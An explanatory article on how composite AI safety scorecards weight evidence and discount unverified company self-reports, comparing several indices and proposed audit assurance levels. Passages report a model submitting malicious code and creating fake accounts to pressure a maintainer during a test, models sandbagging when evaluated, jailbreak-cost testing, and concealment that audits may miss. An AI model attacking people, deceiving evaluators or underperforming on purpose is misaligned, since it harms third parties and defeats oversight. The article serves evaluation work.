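# Discounting composite AI safety scores by the reliability of their evidence

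## What a composite safety score is and what its evidence rests on

A composite AI safety score is a single grade or number for how carefully a company develops and releases AI systems. A rater builds it from separate indicators, such as whether the company tests models for dangerous abilities before release and whether it protects employees who report problems. The evidence for these indicators varies in quality. Much of it comes from the companies themselves, some comes from outsiders who ran a test or saw the records, and some is the rater's interpretation of indirect signs. Discounting a score means adjusting it, or how the rater presents it, to account for evidence that may be unreliable.

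A rater scores two imaginary companies, A and B, on four indicators from 0 to 10, and both average 7.0. The rater's evidence about A comes entirely from A's own documents, which nobody outside the company has checked. For B, outside examiners saw the systems and records and confirmed every item. Do the two companies deserve the same grade?

There is a decent case for giving A and B the same grade. The rater has found nothing wrong at A, whose safety work may be as good as B's, and a lower grade would penalize A for lacking an auditor rather than safeguards. The case against is that readers want the grade to tell them what A does, and the rater knows that only from A itself, which gains from a high grade. If companies overstate their safety even slightly, the best guess about A is below 7.0. The answer therefore depends on what kinds of errors self-reports contain and how averaging affects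 those errors.

### The weighted average

The standard vocabulary for composite scores comes from comparisons of countries. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, defines an indicator as a quantitative or qualitative measure, drawn from observed facts, that can show where a country stands in some area. A composite indicator combines several indicators into one index, based on an underlying model. In AI safety, the indicators describe companies instead of countries.

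Each indicator gets a score, $x_i$, and a weight, $w_i$, which fixes how much it counts. The plain weighted average of $n$ indicators is

$$C = \frac{w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n}{w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_n}$$

Here is how A and B reach their tie:

| Indicator | Weight | A (self-reports) | B (verified) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 0.3 | 8 | 6 |
| Outside testing before release | 0.3 | 6 | 8 |
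| Protection against theft of the model | 0.2 | 8 | 7 |
| Whistleblower protection | 0.2 | 6 | 7 |
| **Weighted average** | 1.0 | **7.0** | **7.0** |

The tie depends on the weights. If a rater who cared more about capability tests and theft set the weights at 0.4, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, A would get 7.4 and B 6.8, with every item score unchanged. The OECD calls weights value judgements whatever method produces them, and that includes equal weights, which treat every item as equally important.

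Equal weights can also hide large differences in how much each topic counts. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks eight promises that AI companies made to the US government into 30 yes-or-no indicators. Seven of the indicators concern public reporting and two concern rewards for outsiders who find flaws. If every indicator counts the same, public reporting makes up 23% of the total and the rewards 7%, though nobody has argued that the first promise matters three and a half times as much as the second.

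The formula does not account for where each $x_i$ came from, so an 8 from a company blog post is treated the same as an 8 from a month-long inspection. The OECD warns that a composite built on soft data with large measurement errors can lead to disputable conclusions, however good the statistical method is.

### Where the evidence comes from

A self-report is evidence that the rated company supplies and nobody outside has checked. It often appears in a system card, a document that a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests and their results. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a nonprofit's scorecard of nine AI companies, summarises the system card for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI concluded that the model had no plausible chance of reaching the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. Two of the tests behind that conclusion used private material: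 41 real bugs from OpenAI's own research experiments, and 20 research and engineering bottlenecks from inside the company. Real bugs probably make a more informative test than a public puzzle set, but outsiders cannot rerun either of these tests, so a rater who scores this indicator has to take both the set-up and the result on trust.

Third-party verification means that someone outside the company saw the system, the records or the staff, or ran the test. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, was running cybersecurity tests on Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 when the model attacked people outside the exercise. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues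 (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, then replayed the scenario in simulation and found that the model frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that attacking would harm real people. A rater can use this finding without trusting Anthropic, because the institute ran the test and published the result itself. The rater does have to trust the institute, whose test set-up had let the attack reach real people.

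Third-party evidence for an indicator can come from verification or evaluation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reserves "verification" for confirming whether a specific claim is true and uses "evaluation" for measuring the properties of a system or an organisation. The July test was an evaluation in this sense. An inspector who confirms that a company's security team has the staff it claims to have is verifying. The paper also notes that companies have inside access but a conflict of interest, while outsiders may be free of that conflict but often lack the access.

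An inferred value is a score that the rater assigns from indirect signs. Raters infer safety culture from news reports, for example, because no document settles whether an engineer would dare to tell a manager that a launch is unsafe. For Meta, the evidence that the Future of Life Institute gave its graders included a BBC report that an arbitration ruling bars a former policy director from promoting her memoir or disparaging the company, with fines of $50,000 per breach. The ruling is a fact, but a rater who uses it to score safety culture must judge what a dispute over a memoir implies about the climate among people who build AI models, and two sensible raters could easily disagree. For DeepSeek and Mistral, the institute's staff found no public record of whistleblowing or retaliation, which could mean that employees are content or that fewer reporters have asked.

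Some evidence falls between these types because an outsider runs the test but the company controls part of what the public learns about it. The AI Security Institute also tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 before release, but Anthropic wrote the summary of the findings that appeared in the system card. OpenAI likewise makes the final decision on what its system cards include about outside assessors' work.

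### Random error and bias

Any of this evidence can be wrong, through either random error or bias. Random error pushes some scores up and others down, with no overall direction. For example, two raters might read the same vague whistleblower policy and give it a 6 and an 8, or a model might do unusually well on a test because of the particular questions that came up. Bias pushes scores in one direction, as when companies describe their safety work a little more generously than it deserves.

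To see what averaging does to each, write a reported score as the true value plus two errors:

$$x_i = t_i + b + e_i$$

Here $t_i$ is the score that a perfectly informed rater would give, $b$ is a bias that all the indicators share, and $e_i$ is random error, which averages zero over many indicators. Let $\sigma$ (the standard deviation) stand for the typical size of the random error. With equal weights, and with errors that have nothing to do with one another, the random error left in the composite has a typical size of

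$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Averaging indicators reduces error because high and low errors largely cancel. If single scores are typically off by 2 points, an average of 4 indicators is typically off by 1 point, an average of 16 by 0.5, and an average of 100 by 0.2.

Averaging does not remove a bias that every indicator shares. If every self-report runs one point high, their average also runs one point high, whether there are 4 of them or 100. Adding indicators then makes the composite more misleading, because it varies less around the wrong number and so looks more trustworthy.

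There is good reason to suspect that company evidence is biased in the same direction across indicators. As the Future of Life Institute points out, developers control both the design of their dangerous-capability tests and what they disclose about them, so they have an incentive to under-report alarming results or choose lenient conditions. That incentive varies little from one indicator to the next.

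There is also a middle case, in which errors travel together without leaning the same way at every company. One hurried or over-optimistic system card may supply the evidence for five indicators, and if the card is off, all five are off. If each pair of errors has a correlation of $\rho$ (0 for unrelated errors, 1 for identical ones), the typical error in the average becomes

$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}}$$

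If $\sigma = 2$ as before and the indicators' errors have a modest correlation of 0.25, the typical error with sixteen indicators is about 1.1 points instead of 0.5, and adding more indicators cannot bring it below 1.0. Five indicators that rest on the same document are closer to one independent piece of evidence than to five.

Bias can also lower a score. Wang and colleagues counted only what companies had themselves published by the end of 2024, and they scored an indicator 0 whenever their search found no sufficient documentation. On the promise to protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, 11 of the 16 companies scored zero and the average was 17%. Some of those companies surely protect their models but prefer not to describe how, a possibility the researchers raise themselves. Scores on that indicator are therefore probably too low if they are read as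 a measure of practice rather than disclosure.

Bias changes a ranking only if it affects some companies more than others. If every company's scores run one point high, all the grades are too generous but the order stays the same. If only self-reports run one point high, a company gains in proportion to their weight in its score. It gains 0.6 points if self-reports carry 60% of the weight, the full point if they carry all of it, and nothing if outsiders have checked everything. With this illustrative one-point bias, A's true average is 6.0 and B's is 7.0, so the two are not really tied.

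### Where a discount can act

A rater who wants to distinguish A from B can change A's score, change the weights on A's indicators, change the certainty attached to A's grade, or decline to grade A.

A rater can correct for bias directly by changing the score. Formulas for doing this differ in how far they move a score and towards what value. With a flat deduction, if self-reports are a point too high on average, the rater takes a point off each, and A drops to 6.0. But companies do not all exaggerate equally, so a company that reported accurately loses a point it had earned, while one that overstated by three points keeps two of them.

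Reducing the weight of self-reported indicators changes a company's score only when its evidence is mixed, and the score can then rise or fall. Halving the weight of every self-reported indicator leaves A at 7.0, because all its evidence is self-reported and the relative weights stay the same. If outsiders confirmed A's 8 for capability tests and the other three indicators kept half their weight, its score would rise to 7.2. If they confirmed only its 6 for outside testing instead, the score would fall to 6.8. Reweighting makes sense as a response to random error, where better-measured items should count for more, but it is a poor way to correct a bias that runs through everything a company publishes. The OECD allows weights that reflect data quality, but cautions that they may favour whatever is readily available and penalise what is harder to measure. Safety culture, for example, would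 count for less because it is hard to verify, regardless of its importance.

The rater can also leave both grades at 7.0 and state how certain each one is. If A's errors are random, with the typical size of 2 points used above, "7.0, give or take 1" is accurate. If they tend upwards, it is misleading, because the truth is more likely to lie below 7.0 than above it. The label can also be verbal, as in the four AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues propose for audits. Auditors rely more on what the company tells them at the lower levels, and can rule out materially significant deception at the highest. Brundage and colleagues put the best current practice at level 1 and consider levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible, so even B's verified 7.0 would carry a fairly modest label today. A certainty label keeps the judgement about safety separate from the judgement about evidence, but it relies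 on people reading it, and a headline that ranks companies from first to ninth will usually leave it out.

Finally, the rater can decline to grade company A until outsiders have checked some minimum share of its indicators. This avoids publishing a score that the evidence doesn't support. But it also discards whatever A did disclose, and a company with something to hide may prefer no grade to a D.

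## How current AI scorecards treat unverified claims

None of the best-known AI scorecards deducts a stated number of points for claims that nobody outside the company has checked. Their makers know about this problem and mostly admit it in print, but they deal with it indirectly. Some let expert graders decide how much to trust a claim, some score only what a company has put in writing, one accounts for the problem in its weights, and some ignore company claims and run their own tests. Each choice affects how much an unverified claim counts, but a reader who sees only the final grade usually can't tell by how much.

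### Grades from a panel of experts

In its Summer 2026 AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks (companies' published policies for managing catastrophic risks), existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Its staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026, mostly from documents the companies had published, but also from news reports, benchmark results and other organisations' assessments. They also sent the companies a 35-question survey, which five answered: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai.

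The staff preferred a company's own documents to secondary reporting wherever possible. This is normal research practice, since the company knows best what it does, but it also gives priority to evidence from the party with the most to gain from a good grade.

Seven outside experts then read the evidence and gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew about, on a scale where A+ is worth 4.3 and F is worth 0. The institute set no weights within a domain, so a reviewer could give whistleblower protection more weight than company structure. It averaged the reviewers' grades to get domain scores, then averaged the six domain scores to get an overall grade. Anthropic came first with 2.66, followed by OpenAI (2.28), Google DeepMind (2.01) and Meta (1.32). Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud scored just under 0.9, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

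Some of these scores are very close to a grade boundary, which the letter grades don't show. The results table rounds down, so OpenAI gets a C because its score is 0.02 short of a C+, although the accompanying text calls its grade a C+. Google DeepMind is 0.01 above the cutoff for its C, and Meta is 0.02 above the cutoff for its D+, so even a tiny discount could change the letter that most readers see.

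The institute applies no official discount to unverified claims. It says that it cannot verify individual company claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful, which it calls a significant limitation given the stakes. But the reviewers did discount some claims on their own initiative. Meta's whistleblowing policy scored reasonably well for quality, but reviewers marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. They also saw gaps between policy and record at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Alibaba Cloud. This seems like the right way to treat a self-report that other evidence contradicts, but it only works when that evidence exists, so a policy that a company quietly ignores can keep its full score.

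Some adjustments were upward. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have no published safety framework, and the institute says their ratings largely reflect the Chinese regulatory environment rather than independent safety leadership. Those ratings are therefore partly inferred from the rules around a company rather than based on evidence of what it does.

Nobody outside the process can tell how big these adjustments were, because the institute keeps individual grades confidential. Suppose two reviewers assess a company with an excellent written policy and a poor record. One grades the policy and gives an A (4.0), the other grades the record and gives a C (2.0), and the domain score is the average, 3.0, or a B. The score would be the same if both reviewers had found the company fairly good and given it a B.

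The averaging also limits how much outside measurement can count. Each domain makes up a sixth of the overall grade, however many indicators it has. Four of the nine indicators under current harms are benchmark results from outside organisations, and they would supply about 7% of a company's overall grade if reviewers weighted the nine equally. One set comes from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that runs the tests itself so that every model faces the same ones, as its *AI Safety Newsletter #66* explains. Outside evidence also enters the grade elsewhere, but less systematically.

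Three indicators under risk assessment cover independent review of a company's safety evaluations, external testing before release, and bug bounties (rewards for people who report flaws). These look like third-party verification, but the evidence that outside testing took place, and on what terms, is often the company's own report.

In 2026 the institute tried to improve on this with questions 17 and 18 of its survey, which ask each company about its relationship with every external evaluator, including financial ties, governance ties and commercial dependency. The aim is to count all outside testing but judge its independence separately. The institute notes that payment from the developer constrains evaluators' independence at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and that other companies disclosed little about their evaluators' governance or freedom to publish. These answers are also self-reports,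 so a company could still describe a dependent evaluator as independent. But a specific false answer is easier to expose than a vague claim, and not every disclosure was flattering. OpenAI, for example, indicated that external testing finished only after a period of broad internal use.

One of the ten information-sharing indicators also gives companies credit for answering the institute's survey. If the indicators in that domain were weighted equally, this one would make up 1.7% of the overall grade. Rewarding openness is fair, but it means a company gains points for supplying more evidence that nobody has checked.

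Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) tells readers in a short methodology note that the grades rest largely on public policies, research, reporting and company disclosures. Only a very careful reader could work out from this how far to trust a grade of C+.

### Scores for what companies put in writing

A rater can avoid having to trust a company by assessing only what the company has written. Anyone can read a policy to check whether it promises to hire an outside auditor, but it is much harder to find out whether the company has hired one.

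In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI, an AI risk management nonprofit, scored 12 companies' safety frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. They derived the criteria from established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores on each criterion range from 0%, if the text never mentions the subject, to 100%, if it meets the highest possible standard. The criteria fall into four equally weighted dimensions: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and governance.

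Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best of the 12 companies' provisions for each criterion would score 54%. The scores describe the frameworks as they stood in 2025; Anthropic, for example, released a new version in February 2026, after the assessment period closed.

One researcher initially scored three of the dimensions, another scored governance, and two more reviewed everything. The published results include quotes and reasoning for all 780 scores, so a reader who doubts a score can look up the passage behind it. Readers cannot check the confidential grades in the AI Safety Index this way.

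SaferAI's method makes one explicit discount, scoring tentative wording such as "we may consider" lower than "we will". It doesn't discount for the chance that a company will break its word. Stelling and colleagues take the text at face value, and they warn that this can cause errors in both directions. A company with strong internal practices but sparse documentation will score too low, and one with detailed promises but poor follow-through will score too high. They say outsiders can't distinguish the two without independent auditing. The criteria also record whether a process exists on paper, not whether it is any good, so a company can score well for promising an audit and then choose an auditor who lacks expertise or independence.

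SaferAI's 2024 assessment used all public documents, including system cards, but the later one leaves system cards out. Stelling and colleagues argue that a framework is a formal commitment to keep doing something, while a system card may record what a company did once. For example, Anthropic described open-ended red-teaming (letting testers hunt for problems without a fixed list) in 2022, but if its current framework doesn't mention the practice, a rater can't tell whether Anthropic still follows it. System cards also vary in depth, even between models from the same company, and some companies publish so much more than others that counting everything could favour the larger ones.

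These are good reasons when judging what companies have promised, but they are less convincing when judging what companies do. A system card's account of a finished test and a framework's promise to run a test next year are both unverified, yet SaferAI's method gives full credit for the promise and none for the account. The account is probably better evidence of what a company does, because it contains specific details that someone could later show to be false.

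Developers' promises may become more reliable as laws start to penalize breaking them. California's SB-53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework. Stelling and colleagues point out that it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation. It would therefore be premature to treat a Californian company's framework as an enforceable contract.

Raters can have ties to companies too. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third with 24%. Stelling and colleagues disclose this, and readers can use the published quotes to check for favouritism. But this is the kind of relationship that questions 17 and 18 of the Future of Life Institute's survey are meant to uncover.

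The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an annual academic scorecard, is explicitly a measure of disclosure. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators covering subjects such as training data, computing power, risks and the effects of a model after release. The average score was 41 out of 100. IBM got 95, while xAI and Midjourney got 14 each.

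A company earns a point by disclosing information in enough detail. For example, Stanford CRFM, the research centre behind the index, includes an indicator on web crawlers (programs that collect text from websites) in its *Anthropic Transparency Report*. A company earns this point by disclosing the crawler's name and how it treats sites that opt out. Checking whether the crawler behaves as described would take a separate investigation, and probably the server logs of the websites it visits.

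The index measures transparency, so it can reasonably give full credit for an unchecked disclosure. But it also shows how much a score can depend on how the rater gets the evidence. In 2023 the researchers compiled public information themselves, and the average score was 37. In 2024 they kept the same 100 indicators but asked companies to submit reports, and the average rose to 58. Companies made new information public on an average of 16.6 indicators each, and Wan and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to this change of method. The set of companies also changed, from 10 to 14, so the two averages aren't perfectly comparable. Still, the companies' underlying practices are unlikely to have improved that much in the seven months between editions.

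The 2025 edition mixed the two methods. Seven companies prepared their own reports, and the researchers gathered information on the other six, using AI agents to search and reviewing the results by hand. The top three companies (IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs) all prepared their own reports, while none of the bottom three (Mistral, Midjourney and xAI) did. Wan and colleagues conclude that the effort companies put in considerably influences their scores. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) puts the drop in scores from the previous year at 17 points, but the indicators also changed for the first time that year, so the companies may not have become less open by that much.

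Wang and colleagues used a stricter rule for their White House scorecard, counting only what companies publish about themselves and excluding leaks, media reports and outside analysis. Companies scored 53% on average, ranging from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI.

Wang and colleagues chose this rule partly for fairness, because it lets companies control their own scores through what they publish. It also makes the company the only possible source of bad news about itself. If a company publishes a policy and then breaks it, it keeps its point even if a newspaper reports the breach. The method gives full credit for self-reports, none for silence, and ignores outside evidence. A score meant to measure practice should do nearly the opposite. Wang and colleagues recognize the limits of public disclosure, and they recommend that companies proactively disclose how they meet their commitments, in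 a form that others can verify.

### How Meta and Google DeepMind swap places

AI Lab Watch comes closest to a reliability discount in its weights. Stein-Perlman (2025), who maintained the site until September 2025, weighted its criteria by their importance for safety and by how much signal they provide. He describes the weights and many of the scores as largely judgment calls.

He doesn't give a formula, but a simple version would multiply the two considerations:

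$$w_i = m_i s_i$$

Here $m_i$ is the importance of a criterion and $s_i$, between 0 and 1, is how much the available evidence reveals about it. Suppose a company scores 80% on one criterion with clear evidence ($s = 1$) and 20% on an equally important one with murky evidence ($s = 0.5$). Weighted by importance alone, its average would be 50%. Including $s_i$ raises the average to 60%, because the bad result counts for less. A reader who sees only the final weights can't tell whether the rater considers the second criterion unimportant or just hard to observe.

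Launching the 2025 version in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, Stein-Perlman (2025) wrote that he didn't feel great about the numbers and mostly saw the site as a collection of information. In the comments, Zac Hatfield-Dodds asked why, in that case, there were so many numbers. Stein-Perlman replied that they convey a lot of real information and that more conservative alternatives would not. Another reader, Anders Lindström, asked what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% would mean. The question is fair, because a percentage looks like a measurement even when it is partly guesswork.

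AI Lab Watch and SaferAI rank Meta and Google DeepMind differently. SaferAI gives Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. Both raters relied on public information that neither could check from inside the companies.

The scorecards disagree about Meta and Google DeepMind mostly because they count different documents. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta's framework contains more explicit commitments on risk modelling (spelling out how a model could lead to harm) and more detailed ones on monitoring after release. Google DeepMind's framework relies more on discretionary phrases, which SaferAI marks down. Other scorecards also consider safety research and system cards, which help Google DeepMind. Stein-Perlman's category scores suggest how much this can matter. Across seven companies, scores ranged from 0% to 70% for safety research and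 from 0% to 44% for testing dangerous capabilities, while no company scored above 5% for protecting model weights and code from theft. The companies differed most in areas where published research and test results count, and SaferAI excludes both.

The swap is also smaller than it sounds, because SaferAI's scores for the two companies are almost tied. Meta's scores on the four dimensions are 23%, 27%, 20% and 15%, which average 21.25%. Google DeepMind's are 22%, 21%, 27% and 12%, which average 20.5%. Google DeepMind leads on risk treatment, the dimension that covers security and safeguards. If the weight of that dimension rises from 25% to 35% and the other three shrink equally, Google DeepMind moves ahead by 21.4% to 21.1%. The rubric jumps from 25% to 50% to 75% in the middle of its range, so a gap of less than one point is too small to show that Meta has the better framework.

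For the safety frameworks domain of its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its underlying evidence, but had its own reviewers assign the grades. They gave Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C-. Both companies had updated their frameworks since SaferAI rated them, so the difference from SaferAI's ratings may be due to the new text or the change of reviewers.

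SaferAI's near-tie is the better guide to what the two companies have promised in their frameworks. AI Lab Watch is better evidence of what they had done by 2025, although its numbers are rougher. A reliability discount can't settle which to use, because the rater has to decide what an indicator is meant to measure before asking how reliable the evidence for it is.

Agreement between scorecards should also count for less than it seems to. The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators, AI Lab Watch's record of safety research and the Center for AI Safety's benchmarks, while Wang and colleagues modelled their method on the 2023 transparency index. Many scorecards also draw on the same system cards and frameworks, so one misleading document can distort several scorecards at once.

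### Tests that the rater runs

The alternative to relying on company documents is to test the models. In July 2026 FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, published a ranking of four leading models by how well their safeguards resist people trying to get around them. The ranking, described in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), uses an attacker's estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak. A universal jailbreak is a reusable method that gets a model to comply with more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a given area, such as cyberattacks.

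FAR.AI tested all four models with the same attacks under the same conditions. Finding a universal jailbreak cost under $300 for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with these attacks would cost more than $14,000. Companies usually compare a model's safeguards with those of its predecessor, so their reports could have shown each model improving without revealing this gap.

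FAR.AI calls its leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health". It tested a representative set of attacks, deliberately held some back, and assumed a low-effort attacker in its headline figures. The $14,000 figure is therefore a lower bound on the cost of breaking a model. A composite score that used this result would not distinguish a model that would cost $15,000 to break from one that would cost $1 million.

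Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a broader test-based index on 1 December 2026, covering 56 models at launch. It combines four public evaluations with one the company developed. The score depends on how often a model refuses harmful requests and how often it answers harmless ones, with more weight on the refusals. Without the harmless requests, a model that refused everything would rank first.

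Artificial Analysis tested proprietary models through their developers' own services. It ran open-weight models, which anyone can download, locally and without separate safety filters. This is realistic, since someone who downloads a model can leave the filters off. But a proprietary model's score can include the effect of its developer's filters, so a difference between its score and an open-weight model's may not come only from how carefully the two companies trained their models.

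Companies had some influence on what the index covers. Artificial Analysis developed an accompanying list of risks in partnership with NVIDIA and Microsoft, with support from other firms, including the model developers AI21 and NAVER. The first version concentrates on harms that industry partners identified as most concerning. It leaves out bias and manipulation, where the right response is a matter of judgement, and data privacy, which depends heavily on context. A rater who relies on the index adopts these choices about what counts as safety, although this influence doesn't let partners change their own results.

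Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, had 17 benchmarks and 78 model reports in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* by late 2026. It keeps its benchmark items private so that developers don't train on them, deliberately or not. This also prevents outsiders from checking the quality of the questions, so readers have to trust Gray Swan instead of the developer. Gray Swan is easier to trust because it isn't grading its own models, but the test itself remains unverified.

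*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed eight safety benchmarks across 192 language models and found that three traits explained most of the differences between models: how strictly they refuse, how truthful they are, and how they handle harms that depend on context. An average of the eight benchmarks therefore combines far fewer than eight independent measurements, and it gives unintended extra weight to any trait that several of them capture.

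The same researchers warn that models may sandbag, or deliberately underperform, when they detect an evaluation. Even when an outside party runs the test, so that the company can't misreport the result, the model may behave differently than it does in ordinary use. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues show that their statistical method can detect naive sandbagging and changes a company makes to a model behind its public interface. More sophisticated sandbagging could be harder to detect.

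A rater can test through a public interface whether a model refuses dangerous requests. The biggest limitation of such tests is that they cannot establish whether employees feel free to report problems, who has the authority to stop a launch, or how well a company protects its model weights. Composite scores for companies need indicators like these, and the evidence for them still comes mainly from documents, surveys and news reports.

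### Source types and discounts compared

The table separates discounts that a rater states from adjustments that follow from the method without appearing in the score.

| Scorecard | Main source types | Stated discount for weak evidence | Hidden adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index, Future of Life Institute | Self-reports, some outside tests, some inferred values | None; assumes official reports are truthful | Reviewers mark down claims that other evidence contradicts, by an unknown amount; answering the survey earns credit |
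| Safety framework ratings, Stelling and colleagues | Self-reports, from framework text only | None for truthfulness; vague promises score below firm ones | System cards and research papers count for nothing |
| AI Lab Watch, Stein-Perlman | Public information and the rater's judgement | Criteria that give less signal get less weight | Readers can't separate signal from importance |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index, Wan and colleagues | Self-reports, which companies submit or researchers compile | None; points reward disclosure | Companies that write their own reports tend to score higher |
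| White House commitments, Wang and colleagues | Self-reports only | None; silence scores zero | News reports and outside analysis count for nothing |
| AI Security Leaderboard, FAR.AI | Third-party tests | None; the ranking uses no company claims | The best results are only lower bounds |
| Safety Index, Artificial Analysis | Third-party tests | None; the index uses no company claims | Proprietary models keep their filters, while open-weight models run without them |
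| Frontier Hazard Tracker, Gray Swan | Third-party tests with private items | None; results come from Gray Swan's own tests | Readers must trust the quality of items they can't see |

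## Grading the source of each indicator

A source, such as a company document, should be graded separately for each claim it is used to support, rather than as reliable or unreliable in general. For example, Anthropic's published whistleblowing policy proves that the company has a public policy. It is much weaker evidence that the policy would protect an engineer who reported a rushed safety test, because a company that punishes dissent could publish the same text.

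### How the claim changes the grade

A rater can ask how much more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false:

$$L = \frac{P(\text{evidence if the claim is true})}{P(\text{evidence if the claim is false})}$$

For the claim that Anthropic has a public whistleblowing policy, $L$ is enormous, because nobody could open the policy on its website if it didn't have one, which makes the bottom of the fraction practically zero. For the claim that the policy protects people, $L$ is much smaller. Suppose, using invented percentages, that 80% of companies that protect whistleblowers publish a good policy, and so do 50% of companies that don't. Then $L$ is 1.6, and a rater who started at 50% should move only to about 62%. Publishing a policy takes little effort, so plenty of companies with a poor culture could do it.

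The Future of Life Institute separates these claims in its AI Safety Index. It looks at how much of a company's whistleblowing policy is public, how good the terms are, and how the company has treated people who spoke up. To judge the terms, it rated 29 features from 0 to 10. Anthropic averaged 5.7 and Google 5.6. Outsiders can check only Anthropic's score, which comes from a published text. Google has no public policy of this kind, and its score comes mainly from its answers to the institute's survey.

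### What makes evidence stronger or weaker

Outsiders need different kinds of access to check different claims. They can use a public chat window to find out whether a model refuses a dangerous request, but they need a version without safeguards to learn what it could do for someone who got past them. They need meeting minutes and interviews to learn whether a safety committee can stop a launch. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testers could use versions of its models without refusal training or filters, and that the longest continuous access before release was between two and three weeks. That is good access for answering questions about a model, but it doesn't help testers check whether a committee can stop a launch.

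Independence is harder to judge than access. Brundage and colleagues argue that an auditor's payment should never depend on the result. They argue that this isn't enough, because the auditor may still expect to lose future work or access if the result is unfavourable. In other industries, a client that supplies more than 10% or 15% of an auditing firm's annual fees counts as a threat to the firm's independence. AI auditors may struggle to stay below such a limit because there are so few frontier companies to audit.

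A company's testers can also differ in independence. OpenAI listed the US and UK government institutes and METR, a nonprofit evaluator, as having no financial ties to it and no commercial dependence on it. It did not list Apollo Research, Irregular or SecureBio, which also test its models, in either category. A rater should therefore grade each tester's findings separately.

A clean report is stronger evidence of safety when testers are free to publish what they find. Suppose half of all models have a serious problem, and testers find it 80% of the time when it exists. If they can publish freely, a model with no published problem still has a 17% chance of having one. If companies block half of the bad findings from publication, the chance rises to 38%. OpenAI's testers can publish what they find by testing a released model independently, but they need OpenAI's approval to publish results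 from before release, when those results could still affect the launch.

Evidence also goes out of date, faster for some claims than for others. Brundage and colleagues suggest checking governance and safety culture once or twice a year, reviewing models again after events such as a release, and monitoring the behaviour of live systems continuously. A year-old inspection of a company's board may still be useful when a month-old test of its chatbot no longer is. In its notes on reporting culture, the Future of Life Institute recommends giving evidence from the past 24 months twice the weight of older cases, though its stated reason is to reward reform.

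Even recent evidence can come from a different model from the one being scored. The index assesses Google DeepMind on Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the controlled trial that measured how much AI helps novices with biological lab work used Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google DeepMind also modified Gemini 3.1 Pro after its final round of safety tests. To its credit, it described the changes, but the tests covered a slightly different model from the one people use.

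### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues combine many of these properties in their four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs. Each level has a typical length and depth of access and leaves certain kinds of error possible.

| Level | Time | Main access | What an audit can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through a software interface; some internal documents; the company's written statements | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and paperwork | Gaps between paperwork and practice; undisclosed models; any deliberate concealment |
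| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some access to model internals; samples of training and test logs; staff interviews | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; departures from policy in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models and training data; relevant internal communications | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
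| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; hardware checks; unannounced inspections by several teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion |

At AAL-1, auditors mostly take the company's statements at face value. At AAL-2, they rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They repeat some of the company's tests and confirm that the model they examine is the one customers use. But they assume that the areas they sample are typical and that the company isn't actively deceiving them.

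Random checks work better against mistakes than against lies. Suppose a company has run 20 safety tests and made errors in 3 of them, and auditors pick 5 at random to check. They have a 60% chance of picking at least one of the faulty tests. But if the company knows about the 3 faulty tests and leaves them off the list it gives the auditors, they won't find any of them even if they check every test on the list. The auditors also need a way to tell whether the list is complete. At the higher levels, they do this through compute accounting, which tracks the company's use of computing power so that an undeclared training run would show up as a gap in the totals.

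Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and an AAL-3 or AAL-4 audit several million dollars a year. At these prices, most composite scores will have to rely on audits at the lower levels for some time.

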